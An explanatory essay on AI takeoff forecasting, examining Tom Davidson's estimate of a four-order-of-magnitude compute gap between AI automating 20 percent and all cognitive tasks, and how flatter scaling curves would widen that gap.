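# How flatter AI scaling would change the compute gap between partial and full automation

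## The 2023 takeoff model and the gap it measures

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of human work to being able to do all of it. Some forecasters expect it to take months, others decades. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), estimated how much more computing it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. Davidson then simulated how long the largest training runs would take to grow by that factor, and the median result was about three years.

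The factor of 10,000 depends on a judgement about how much AI improves with each tenfold increase in compute. If it improves less than Davidson assumed, the compute gap between partial and full automation is probably wider, and getting from one to the other takes longer unless something else speeds up.

A short takeoff leaves little time between clear warnings of danger and when it is too late to prevent it. It also leaves little time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. Competitors have less time to catch up with the leader, so power is more likely to become concentrated.

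### Effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

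The number of operations alone doesn't determine how capable an AI system is, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. These gains in algorithmic efficiency can be measured as the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, or as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both.

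Effective compute puts better algorithms and bigger training runs on one scale. It is the number of operations that the algorithms of a fixed base year would have needed to reach the same result. Davidson's base year is 2020. If today's algorithms need half as many operations as those of 2020, each operation today counts as two. For the largest training run at any moment, the formula is:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

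The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind Davidson's summary, puts the rental price of an Nvidia A100 chip at $1 an hour and its performance at about 10^14 operations a second. That comes to about 3.6 × 10^17 operations per dollar, so a $100 million training run uses 3.6 × 10^25. If the developer's algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run counts as 3.6 × 10^26 of effective compute. With 2020 algorithms, reaching the same figure would take $1 billion.

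Over a few years, the factors multiply into a very large increase. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier.

The scale rests on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, however vast, would have been enough to train fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment and design the training run. Under this assumption, software progress only reduces the compute needed. Someone who thinks full automation needs a kind of algorithm that did not exist in 2020, and that no amount of compute could replace, will reject the scale.

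A milder worry is that the formula applies the same software multiplier whatever the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on scale, so much of what is counted as algorithmic progress may result from growth in compute. If so, the product can still be a useful summary, but its factors are less independent than they look.

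### From one threshold to two

Davidson took the method from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and in what year somebody could afford it.

Nobody could measure the first quantity, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made several estimates of how much computing went into "training" it. *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a median of about 10^28 FLOP for the computing a brain does between birth and age 32, and about 10^41 FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra put most of the weight on estimates in between, which start from the brain's processing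 power and the amount of data a neural network of that size would need. Cotra then projected algorithms, chip prices and spending forward until their product reached the requirement, and settled on a median date of 2050.

Cotra's model gives one threshold and one date. Davidson added a lower threshold, for AI that is economically important but still far from complete, and let AI speed up the research that leads from the lower threshold to the upper one. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the lower threshold is 10^32 FLOP and the upper is 10^36 FLOP, both with 2020 algorithms. The upper threshold is one order of magnitude above Cotra's median because full automation is more demanding than transformative impact. The ratio between the two thresholds is the effective-compute gap, which Davidson calls the "effective FLOP gap".

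To place the lower threshold, Davidson measures partial capability as the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. A cognitive task is any work that a person could do remotely or that the brain does during a physical job, such as when a plumber interprets what a leak looks and sounds like and decides what to try. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from doing it in 2020. For example, a lawyer on $100 an hour who spends 300 hours a year drafting contracts adds $30,000 to the weight of drafting. A task's share is everyone's earnings from that task divided by everyone's total earnings.

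The weights are fixed at 2020 values, so the measure stays consistent as prices and jobs change. However, it excludes work invented since 2020, and nobody has a full list of tasks to check AI against. Davidson acknowledges both problems.

AI can *readily perform* a task if organisations could profitably do the engineering and rearrange their workflows to let AI take it on, and could finish within a year of making that a priority. A system that could handle insurance claims only after five years of rebuilding the insurer's records would not qualify. AI can *readily automate* a task if there are also enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, an excellent email-writing system on one server can perform the task, but automating it would take many more servers.

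Davidson uses both notions, and they are easy to confuse. The gap depends on what AI can readily perform, because that is determined by training. The takeoff times in the results run from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. The distinction hardly matters in most of Davidson's simulations, because a world with enough chips to train such a system has more than enough to run many copies of it. It matters more if full automation needs little training compute, since chips to run the systems could then be scarce.

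Davidson admits that starting at 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles could push AI past 5 percent without much happening elsewhere, and by 50 percent the economy might already have changed radically. Twenty percent is also convenient to express in money. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to pay for labour, so AI that could take over a fifth of that work could add about $10 trillion a year. Actual use could lag far behind, because the threshold marks what AI could do if organisations deployed it wherever it was profitable.

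Davidson borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills are a landscape and AI capability is water rising over it. The water covered arithmetic and chess long ago, while art and science stand on higher ground. If each region's area is its share of 2020 pay and effective compute sets the water level, then a fifth of the land is under water at the 20 percent threshold, and all of it is at the full-automation threshold. The gap is the rise in water level between the two thresholds, measured in OOMs of effective compute.

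### Dividing the gap by the speed

The time follows by division:

takeoff time = effective-compute gap ÷ crossing speed

The crossing speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, in OOMs per year. Effective compute is the product of three factors, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

The *Takeoff speeds report* has a worked example with a gap wider than Davidson's best guess. In it, full automation takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and some weaker AI takes 10^30, a gap of 6 OOMs. Spending on the largest run grows at 30 percent a year, operations per dollar at 40 percent and software at 40 percent, for a total of 110 percent.

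These rates add because they are instantaneous, like continuously compounded interest. A rate of 110 percent therefore means growth each year by a factor of e^1.1 (about 3, not 2.1), which is about 0.478 OOMs. At that rate, crossing six OOMs takes 6 / 0.478, or about 13 years.

The rates in the example are illustrative, and the real ones have been higher. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It has actually grown about 10.7-fold a year, or slightly more than one OOM, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on Epoch AI's data. The forecasts were too low mostly because they had algorithmic efficiency growing by about 30 percent a year, when it roughly tripled each year.

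Based on indirect evidence about AI systems and brains, Davidson's best guess for the gap from 20 to 100 percent of tasks is 4 OOMs, though he found anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible. At the speed in the example, 4 OOMs would take more than eight years. The median of about three years comes from the Full Takeoff Model, an economic simulation that Epoch AI programmed and ran 10,000 times with different inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The median is much shorter mainly because AI in the simulation does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up progress across the gap.

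Davidson's views have changed since 2023. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a short post responding to work by the AI evaluator METR, concludes that AI is closer to fully automating AI research than Davidson had thought, and is getting there faster. The post covers only AI research, not the whole economy, and gives no new estimate of the 4 OOMs.

### What flatter scaling means

The slope is how much capability AI gains per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent over 4 OOMs, an average slope of 20 percentage points per OOM. Scaling is flatter if the true slope is smaller than the forecaster assumed.

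This is different from a slowdown in the growth of compute, though people often confuse the two, as they did with GPT-5. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly 2 OOMs larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and headlines declared scaling dead. But because GPT-5 used less pretraining compute, it is weak evidence about how much using more would have helped.

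Slower compute growth and flatter scaling affect different terms in the core equation. Slower compute growth lowers the crossing speed without changing the gap, while flatter scaling across the range between the thresholds widens the gap. Either one lengthens takeoff, so two years of disappointing progress would not be enough to identify the cause without knowing how much effective compute went into the models.

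Ordinary diminishing returns are a different matter again, and the model already includes them. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to experiments, that relates compute to a model's average error in predicting unseen text, its pretraining loss. The usual form is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each OOM of compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same proportion. Say the proportion is 10 percent. The removable part then goes from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, so the improvements get smaller while each one costs ten times as much compute as the one before. That can look like a technology running out of steam, but it is exactly what the formula predicts with α unchanged.

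Each OOM in a compute gap also takes ten times as many extra operations as the one before it. Going from 10^32 to 10^33 takes 9 × 10^32 extra operations, and going from 10^35 to 10^36 takes a thousand times as many. Davidson's 4 OOMs already include this increase. Scaling would be flatter than assumed if each OOM removed 5 percent of the removable loss instead of the 10 percent the forecaster expected.

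It would also be flatter if loss fell on schedule but AI became able to do fewer new tasks than expected, and a curve of pretraining loss would not show this. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Better reinforcement learning could therefore raise the share of tasks AI can do without changing the loss.

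Charts of loss over time need the same care, because they show a rate per year rather than a slope against effective compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that, on OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Converting those rates into a slope would require an estimate of each model's effective compute that wasn't derived from its loss.

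## How the estimate of four orders of magnitude was reached

Nobody could measure the effective-compute gap in 2023, because no AI had reached either threshold. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates it from eight considerations, each weighted from 1 to 5. Five come with a figure for the gap, and the other three either limit its size or are reasons to raise or lower the estimate. The last column of the table shows which considerations depend on the slope.

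| Consideration | What it implies for the gap | Weight | Depends on the slope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-automation threshold | At most about 12 OOMs | 5 | No |
| Limits of 2022 systems | Lowers that maximum | 3 | Partly |
| Horizon length | Over 5 OOMs | 2 (more if full automation takes a lot of compute) | No |
| Differences between domains | Over 3 OOMs, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 | Partly |
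| Progress within one domain | Over 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 | Yes, by analogy |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 | Yes, by analogy |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller, with no figure | 4 | Indirectly |

If the figure for human brains is 2.5 OOMs, the weighted average of the five figures is 4.2 OOMs. Davidson based his best guess of about 4 partly on an average of this kind, after some adjustments to the table.

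### Upper limits

AI in 2022 could not readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, so the 20 percent threshold had to be higher than the compute used in the largest training run of the time, which was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's language model PaLM. Davidson's full-automation threshold of 10^36 FLOP is roughly 12 orders of magnitude above that run, so the gap between the two thresholds could not be larger than that.

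Davidson thought the systems of 2022 were far short of the 20 percent threshold, which lowers the maximum gap. After reading papers on scaling and trying out GPT-2 and GPT-3, he judged that the threshold was above 10^27 FLOP. A rough extrapolation gives a higher figure. Market estimates, whose reliability Davidson could not vouch for, suggested that the value AI adds to the economy doubled about every two years, while the largest training runs grew by about 1 OOM in the same time. If 2022 systems could have added $500 billion a year, about 1 percent of what the world pays for labour, reaching 20 percent would take a little over four doublings. At one OOM per doubling, the threshold would be above 3 × 10^28 FLOP. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap is then at most 7 or 8 OOMs.

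These limits matter most if full automation is easier than Davidson expected. His best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude if full automation requires 10^30 FLOP, and rises to 5 or 6 if it requires 10^38 or more.

The simulations use a smaller gap than the headline estimate of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson explains in the summary that the median gap across the runs is about 3.3 OOMs, because low full-automation thresholds leave no room for large gaps. The median takeoff of about three years corresponds to this smaller gap.

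### Horizon length

Horizon length, a concept from Cotra's work on biological anchors, is the average amount of data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might have to work for months before the results of its decisions are clear, so it would use months of compute to get a single piece of feedback.

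Suppose AI can learn some valuable tasks with a horizon of one second, while full automation needs a horizon of one year and a model at least as large. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the gap is at least 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson expected a smaller difference, because even the easier tasks probably need more than a second and full automation may need less than a year. The difference between ten seconds and one month is about 5 orders of magnitude.

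He gave this a low weight because he had doubts about the concept and did not know whether the two kinds of AI would need very different horizons. He found it more convincing if full automation takes an enormous amount of compute, because long horizons would then probably be part of the reason, while AI with short horizons could still do a lot of valuable work.

### Differences between domains

Some tasks are much easier for AI than others that people find equally hard. They may offer plenty of examples to learn from, have answers that are easy to check, or resemble what the model did in pretraining. Other tasks, such as driving, demand very high reliability. The more tasks differ in these ways, the larger the gap between the compute needed to automate the first fifth of them and the compute needed to automate the last.

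Davidson estimated the gap using projections by the researcher Lukas Finnveden of how GPT models' scores on a range of benchmarks would rise with training compute. The gap corresponds to the extra compute required to pass 90 percent on the last benchmark compared with the first. This is about four orders of magnitude if scores rise in a straight line and about five if they follow an S-shaped curve.

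Davidson then made three adjustments:

- One benchmark is a text-completion test, which is very close to what GPT models do in training. Without it, the spread is about 4 OOMs.
- Researchers had since found a more efficient way to scale up models, so he subtracted 1 OOM.
- People choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, so benchmarks vary less in difficulty than real work does. These ones also cover only language. He added 2 OOMs for this.

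The result is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), though the final adjustment of 2 is a guess. Finnveden's projections also leave out ANLI, the benchmark on which models did worst. Including it would probably have widened the spread, but Davidson did not adjust for it. He thought 8 OOMs was possible, partly because systems that learn by trial and error, such as the game-playing AlphaStar, had used far more compute than language models of similar size.

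### Progress within one domain

Another approach is to estimate how much AI improves at one kind of work as training compute grows. GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson assumed that its algorithms were about three times as efficient. On that assumption, GPT-3 had about 300 times as much effective compute, a difference of about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

People who had used both models could judge roughly how large the improvement was. Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could readily perform 20 percent of language-based tasks, about two more improvements of that size would let it perform all of them. At 2.5 orders of magnitude each, two improvements make 5, which he reduced to 4 because of better scaling methods.

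The 2.5 OOMs per jump is a reasonable estimate of a real quantity, but the number of jumps is not, because nobody had measured what share of language tasks either model could do. Assuming three jumps would give 7.5 OOMs before the reduction.

Go offers a better comparison with human ability because players have Elo ratings, which measure strength from game results. The best player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo by 300 to 700 points, so covering that range takes between four and nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Since intermediate amateurs are hardly ever paid to play Go, the range can instead start just below professional level, which cuts it to about 1,400 points, or 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

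The GPT comparison gives 4 OOMs and the Go comparison gives about 1, but the table uses 5. Davidson raised the figure because covering all valuable work is harder than covering one domain. That is fair, especially for Go, but the table already has a separate row for differences between domains, so the 5 OOMs partly double-counts them. Davidson also says he trusts the Go comparison more than the GPT one, but it has little visible effect on the result.

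### Animal and human brains

Human brains have about three times the processing power of chimpanzee brains. Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", which makes a human equivalent to a system roughly ten times larger. When AI developers make a model ten times larger, they also train it on about ten times as much data, so training compute grows a hundredfold. If chimp-level AI could do less than 20 percent of cognitive tasks and human-level AI could do them all, the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. It would be about one if training compute scaled with a brain's lifetime computation, since chimps and humans spend about the same amount of time learning.

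The same method applied to rats gives 4 to 6 orders of magnitude. This assumes rats could do a fifth of all cognitive work if evolution had selected them for it, which Davidson says is "not crazy". He finds the chimp comparison more plausible. Neither comparison can be checked, because neither animal does human work.

The comparison between people starts from data. Davidson spent a few hours on studies of brain size and intelligence, and concluded that 10 percent more brain volume might add about 4.5 IQ points. From there the calculation runs as follows:

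1. It takes about 24 successive increases of 10 percent to make something ten times as large, because ln(10) / ln(1.1) ≈ 24.
2. If each increase adds 4.5 points, a tenfold increase adds about 110 points.
3. If a larger AI model gains as much as a larger brain does, a model ten times the size also gains 110 points.
4. A model ten times the size takes 100 times the training compute, or 2 OOMs.

A gain of 110 points could take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson thought this would cover the range from under 20 percent of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them, which makes the gap two orders of magnitude.

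Going from an IQ of 70 to 125 instead halves the gap to 1 order of magnitude (OOM). Assuming that a larger system needs no more experience to learn from also halves it, and the two changes together reduce it to 0.5 OOMs. Davidson settled on about 1 OOM from the calculation itself, then raised his estimate to 2 or 3 because AI's abilities are so uneven. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do.

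The weakest step is the extrapolation, which assumes that an effect seen across the modest differences in people's brain size repeats 24 times. The calculation also converts IQ points into a share of paid work without any data on which jobs people at each IQ level could do.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's work objected to the fourth step. The reviewer accepted that species with more neurons take longer to develop. Cats, with 250 million neurons in the cortex, reach one stage of understanding that hidden objects still exist at about two weeks, while humans, with 16.3 billion, reach it at about eight months. But the reviewer knew of no evidence that people with larger brains need more experience than other people, and without such evidence the comparison gives 1 OOM instead of 2.

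### Practical barriers to partial automation

The last consideration is that companies may get little out of AI until it can do almost the whole job, if parts of a job are awkward to hand over. Giving a presentation, for example, involves finding information, planning, writing, checking for errors and speaking. An AI system might write well from a plan in exactly the right format, but someone still has to produce that plan.

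Davidson illustrates this with a toy example in which there are 100 basic tasks and each job uses 90 of them. AI learns the tasks one by one in random order, and a company can start to automate a job only when AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. Most jobs therefore stay untouched until AI can do about 89 of the 100 tasks. All the jobs then go from barely affected to fully automated as AI learns the last few tasks.

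This argument applies to the gap because the definition of "readily perform" allows companies only a year to rearrange their work. If workflows are awkward, AI must be more capable to reach the 20 percent threshold, which brings that threshold closer to full automation.

The reviewer preferred to model delays in deployment directly. A delay can shorten takeoff just as a smaller gap does, but progress along the way may look quite different. Davidson gives practical barriers as much weight as differences between domains but gives no figure for them, so a reader can't tell how far they lowered the estimate.

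### Which considerations depend on the slope

The five figures have a combined weight of 14, and 12 of those points belong to considerations that depend at least partly on the slope. The exception is horizon length, which is a ratio between the lengths of two kinds of training example and would be the same if every model improved more slowly with scale.

The slope of AI scaling affects the compute gap most directly within a single domain. If each order of magnitude of compute had improved GPT models by half as much, the same improvement would take twice as many orders of magnitude. Finnveden's projections are similar, because flatter curves pass 90 percent at points further apart. The other causes of differences between domains, such as the supply of examples, don't depend on the slope.

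The evidence from brains is less straightforward to use, because the relationship between brain size and intelligence doesn't depend on how well AI scales. Davidson has to assume that AI models gain as much from being larger as brains do. If AI scaling is flatter than that, the figures from brains are too low.

The limits of 2022 systems have the opposite effect. If each order of magnitude of compute adds less economic value, AI needs more compute to reach 20 percent of tasks, which narrows the gap unless the full-automation threshold also rises. The slope affects practical barriers only by changing how long AI takes to cross the gap. Davidson notes that if the crossing took many decades, companies could reorganize their work to use partial automation. Flatter scaling could make the crossing that slow, which would weaken this reason for expecting a small gap.

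Davidson had already adjusted for better scaling by taking 1 OOM off both the GPT estimate and Finnveden's spread. He did this mainly because of the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result from DeepMind. It showed that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of data they used, and that a better balance would get more out of the same compute. Davidson also expected better prompting, fine-tuning and other techniques to improve scaling further by the time AI was crossing the gap. If scaling proves flatter than he expected, the obvious change is to reverse these reductions, which would raise the weighted average by about half an OOM.

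It is debatable whether better ways to scale models should count towards a smaller gap. Davidson measures the gap with 2020 algorithms, so they should count as software progress, which raises the speed at which the gap is crossed. Counting them both ways makes takeoff look too short. One defence is that his definition gives the experts of 2020 a few years to experiment, and they might well have discovered the Chinchilla law in that time. This defence is harder to make for techniques that nobody had invented when he was writing.

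### Other estimates of the gap

Other forecasters have used figures from 2 to about 10 OOMs, but much of the spread comes from measuring between different points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, put his own estimates into Davidson's model when it came out. He used a gap of 2 OOMs, measured the same way Davidson does, and a full-automation threshold of 3 × 10^29 FLOP. His gap is close to the 2 or 3 OOMs that Davidson would expect with a threshold of 10^30 FLOP. Their gaps differ because they disagree about how hard full automation is.

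*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, replaces the fixed gap with a "FLOP gap fraction":

FLOP gap fraction = OOMs from the lower threshold to full automation ÷ OOMs from the largest existing training run to full automation

Epoch starts from a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest at the beginning of 2025. Full automation takes 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. The gap between partial and full automation is set as a fraction of that distance. With a fraction of 1, automation starts to rise as soon as training runs grow beyond their present size, while with a fraction near 0 it barely rises until AI is close to full automation. The paper gives the default fraction as 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, so the gap is 5.6 or 5.9 OOMs. The allowed range of 0.4 to 0.8 corresponds to 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs.

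The default starts from several studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade. On recent trends, training compute grows by about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in that time, so roughly 6 of the 11 OOMs to full automation would remain. Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is weak.

GATE's gap looks wider than Davidson's partly because of where it starts. The paper's formula starts at 20 percent of tasks, but in the simulation AI can do 10 percent at the lower threshold, and its share then rises by the same amount with each OOM. At that rate, going from 20 to 100 percent takes eight-ninths of the gap, or 5.0 to 5.3 OOMs. GATE also covers all labour, including physical work, which Davidson's measure leaves out.

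There are reasons to expect a fast takeoff besides a narrow gap. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median expectation. Greenblatt does not discuss the gap, and mainly objects that GATE in effect ignores the possibility that AI will work faster or better than any human, which could greatly speed up research.

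A 2025 recalibration of Davidson's model measures the gap from 1 percent of tasks and sets it at 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with 2 to get from 1 to 20 percent and Davidson's 4 from there to full automation. Its fast scenario uses 4.5 OOMs and its slow one uses 8. If the part above 20 percent changes in proportion, these correspond to 3 and 5.3 OOMs on Davidson's measure. The central scenario cuts the full-automation threshold to 2 × 10^32 FLOP but keeps the gap at 6 OOMs. By Davidson's reasoning, such a large cut should also have narrowed the gap.

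The widest figure, about 10 OOMs, comes from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which gives it as the largest plausible gap suggested by detailed investigations such as Cotra's and Davidson's, not as its own estimate. Two differences in definition make this gap wider. It starts when AI first has a noticeable effect on the whole economy, which could be well before AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and it ends when AI can automate the entire economy, including physical work that may need much better robots.

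On Davidson's definition, the central estimates range from about 2 to a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because none of them is an independent measurement. GATE takes the idea of the gap from Davidson and its full-automation threshold from Cotra, while Kokotajlo and the 2025 recalibration use Davidson's model itself.

### Evidence and intuition

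The reviewer thought the treatment of the gap was a serious weakness and that Davidson had probably made the gap too small. One objection is that progress within a single domain is the wrong kind of evidence. AI has long surpassed the best humans at some tasks while remaining hopeless at others, so the range of human skill in Go is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest work. That seems right, but removing the figure for progress within one domain only lowers the weighted average from 4.2 to 4.0 OOMs.

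The reviewer's more important objection is that the figures from brains are lower bounds, because they ignore how uneven AI's abilities are. Tasks differ both in how much intelligence they demand of people and in how much harder they are for machines. Comparing brains covers only the first difference, while AI has to cover both. The reviewer argues that when several lower bounds differ, the right choice is roughly the largest of them, and averaging them makes no sense. Without the two brain figures, the weighted average is 5 OOMs.

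That may go too far. Davidson had already raised his brain figures to allow for uneven abilities, so they are no longer pure lower bounds. When several bounds are this rough, the largest quite likely has the largest error. The reviewer also measures the gap from the easiest valuable task to the hardest, which is wider than Davidson's gap from 20 percent to 100 percent. Even so, the argument is a good reason to think 4 OOMs is on the low side if Davidson's full-automation threshold is right. The reviewer still thought takeoff could be much faster than Davidson predicted, because of new algorithmic tricks that his model can't represent.

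Researchers knew roughly how much compute GPT-3 took, how AlphaGo's rating rose with training and how brain size relates to IQ, but none of these measures how much work AI can do. To convert them into a share of cognitive tasks, Davidson guessed that it would take two more jumps like the one to GPT-3, that real work varies by 2 OOMs more than benchmarks do, and that an IQ range of 110 points covers most of the economy. He also chose the weights by judgement. Davidson describes the estimates as only "weakly informed" by evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander calls considerations like these "hand-wavy" in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

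The evidence is more useful for ruling out extremes than for choosing a specific value. A gap well above 8 orders of magnitude is hard to reconcile with a full-automation threshold of 10^36 FLOP and the poor performance of 2022 systems. A gap well below 1 order of magnitude would require AI to become good at nearly everything at almost the same time, although its abilities have been uneven so far. Between those limits, the choice of 4 is mostly intuition, and someone could defend 3 or 6 from the same evidence. Changing one guess from two GPT-sized jumps to three raises the weighted average about as much as reversing both of Davidson's reductions for better scaling.

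## From a smaller slope to a wider gap

Davidson's simulation takes the width of the gap as an input. It interpolates between the thresholds for partial and full automation to find how much compute AI needs for 50 or 80 percent of tasks, as the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains. The chosen gap therefore determines the slope. Someone who doubts that slope has to start with a different one and work out the gap it implies.

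If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, that is one division:

gap = capability distance ÷ slope

The distance from 20 to 100 percent of tasks is 80 percentage points. At 20 points per OOM the gap is 4 OOMs, and at 10 points per OOM it is 8. Because the gap is the distance divided by the slope, overestimating the slope causes a larger error in the gap than underestimating it by the same amount. If we assume 20 points per OOM and the true slope is 30, the gap shrinks by 1.3 OOMs, to 2.7. If the true slope is 10, the gap grows by 4 OOMs.

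### Four flatter curves

A slope can also start out as expected and get worse later. The table compares four flatter curves with the 4 OOM baseline.

| Slope | Percentage points gained in each successive OOM | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4 OOMs |
| Half as steep throughout | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 OOMs |
| Half as steep after the first 2 OOMs | 20, 20, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6 OOMs |
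| Each OOM yields 20 percent less than the one before | 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2, … | About 7.2 OOMs |
| Each OOM yields 25 percent less than the one before | 20, 15, 11.3, 8.4, … | Never closes |

The last two rows are geometric series. If each OOM yields a fraction d less than the one before, the total gain after n OOMs is

gain = 20 × (1 − (1 − d)^n) ÷ d

For d = 0.2, the gain reaches 80 points when 0.8^n = 0.2, so n = ln(0.2) / ln(0.8), or about 7.2. For d = 0.25, reaching 80 points would require 0.75^n = 0, which no finite n satisfies. In that case, the share of tasks AI can do reaches 92 percent after 8 OOMs and 97.5 percent after 12, and keeps rising slowly.

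In that last case, the gap depends heavily on what counts as "all" tasks. Davidson's definition is "virtually all". If 99 percent is enough, the gap is about 15 OOMs, which is finite but still very large. With a 20 percent decline, lowering the threshold to 99 percent only reduces the gap from 7.2 to 7.0 OOMs.

The gap stops closing when the decline reaches one divided by the baseline gap in OOMs. This threshold is 25 percent for a 4 OOM baseline but only about 17 percent for a 6 OOM baseline. A slope that keeps falling therefore affects forecasts more if they already assume a wide gap.

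Early progress is a poor guide to which curve AI is on. After 2 OOMs, AI can do 56 percent of tasks if the gain per OOM shrinks by 20 percent each time, and 55 percent if it shrinks by 25 percent. That difference is too small to measure, yet the first curve reaches full automation after about 5 more OOMs and the second never does. On the curve whose slope halves after 2 OOMs, the first 2 OOMs show no sign of the slowdown.

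### The same calculation with a power law

Scaling laws describe loss, and loss doesn't fall in a straight line. In the formula loss = E + A × C^(−α), suppose the removable part, meaning the loss above the floor E, is R₁ at the 20 percent threshold and R₂ at the full-automation threshold. Solving for compute at both points and taking the ratio gives

gap in OOMs = log₁₀(R₁ ÷ R₂) ÷ α

On the earlier example curve, where each OOM removes 10 percent of the removable loss, α is about 0.046, and 4 OOMs reduce the removable loss from 1.00 to 0.66. Each OOM lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the gap stays at 4 OOMs because the forecaster who used this curve had already accounted for that. If α is half as large, each OOM removes only about 5 percent, and reaching 0.66 takes 8 OOMs.

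The constant A drops out of the formula. A larger A raises the compute needed for both thresholds by the same factor, so the gap between them stays the same.

The compute needed also depends on the floor, however. If total loss has to fall from 2.00 to 1.66 and the forecaster puts the floor at 1.00, the result is the 4 OOMs above. If the floor is really 1.20 and α is unchanged, the removable part has to shrink from 0.80 to 0.46, which takes 5.3 OOMs. With a floor of 1.50 it takes about 11, and with a floor above 1.66 no amount of compute is enough. A forecaster could easily make this error, because it is hard to estimate the floor from losses measured far above it.

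Halving α is a large change compared with at least one real difference between algorithms. Davidson's reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, cites experiments by Droppo and Elibol (2021) on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and transformers, the kind behind today's language models. Both had the same floor, 0.307, but the exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. An improvement that takes a transformer 4 OOMs would take an LSTM about 4.7 (4 × 0.197 / 0.167). Going back to LSTMs would therefore widen the gap by less than a fifth. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a slightly inferior design would not be enough to double the gap.

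A scaling curve with ordinary diminishing returns already assumes that each extra order of magnitude of compute costs more and lowers loss by less, so these effects are no reason to widen a gap estimated from that curve. The gap would be wider if the exponent were smaller, the loss floor were higher, or each order of magnitude added fewer new tasks than expected.

The one exception is a forecast that ignores the power law and extends the first OOM's gain in a straight line. It will underestimate the gap even if the scaling law holds, because each OOM normally lowers loss by less than the one before. If the share of tasks rises in proportion to the absolute fall in loss, and each OOM lowers loss by 10 percent less than the previous one, the series formula gives a gap of 4.8 OOMs instead of 4.

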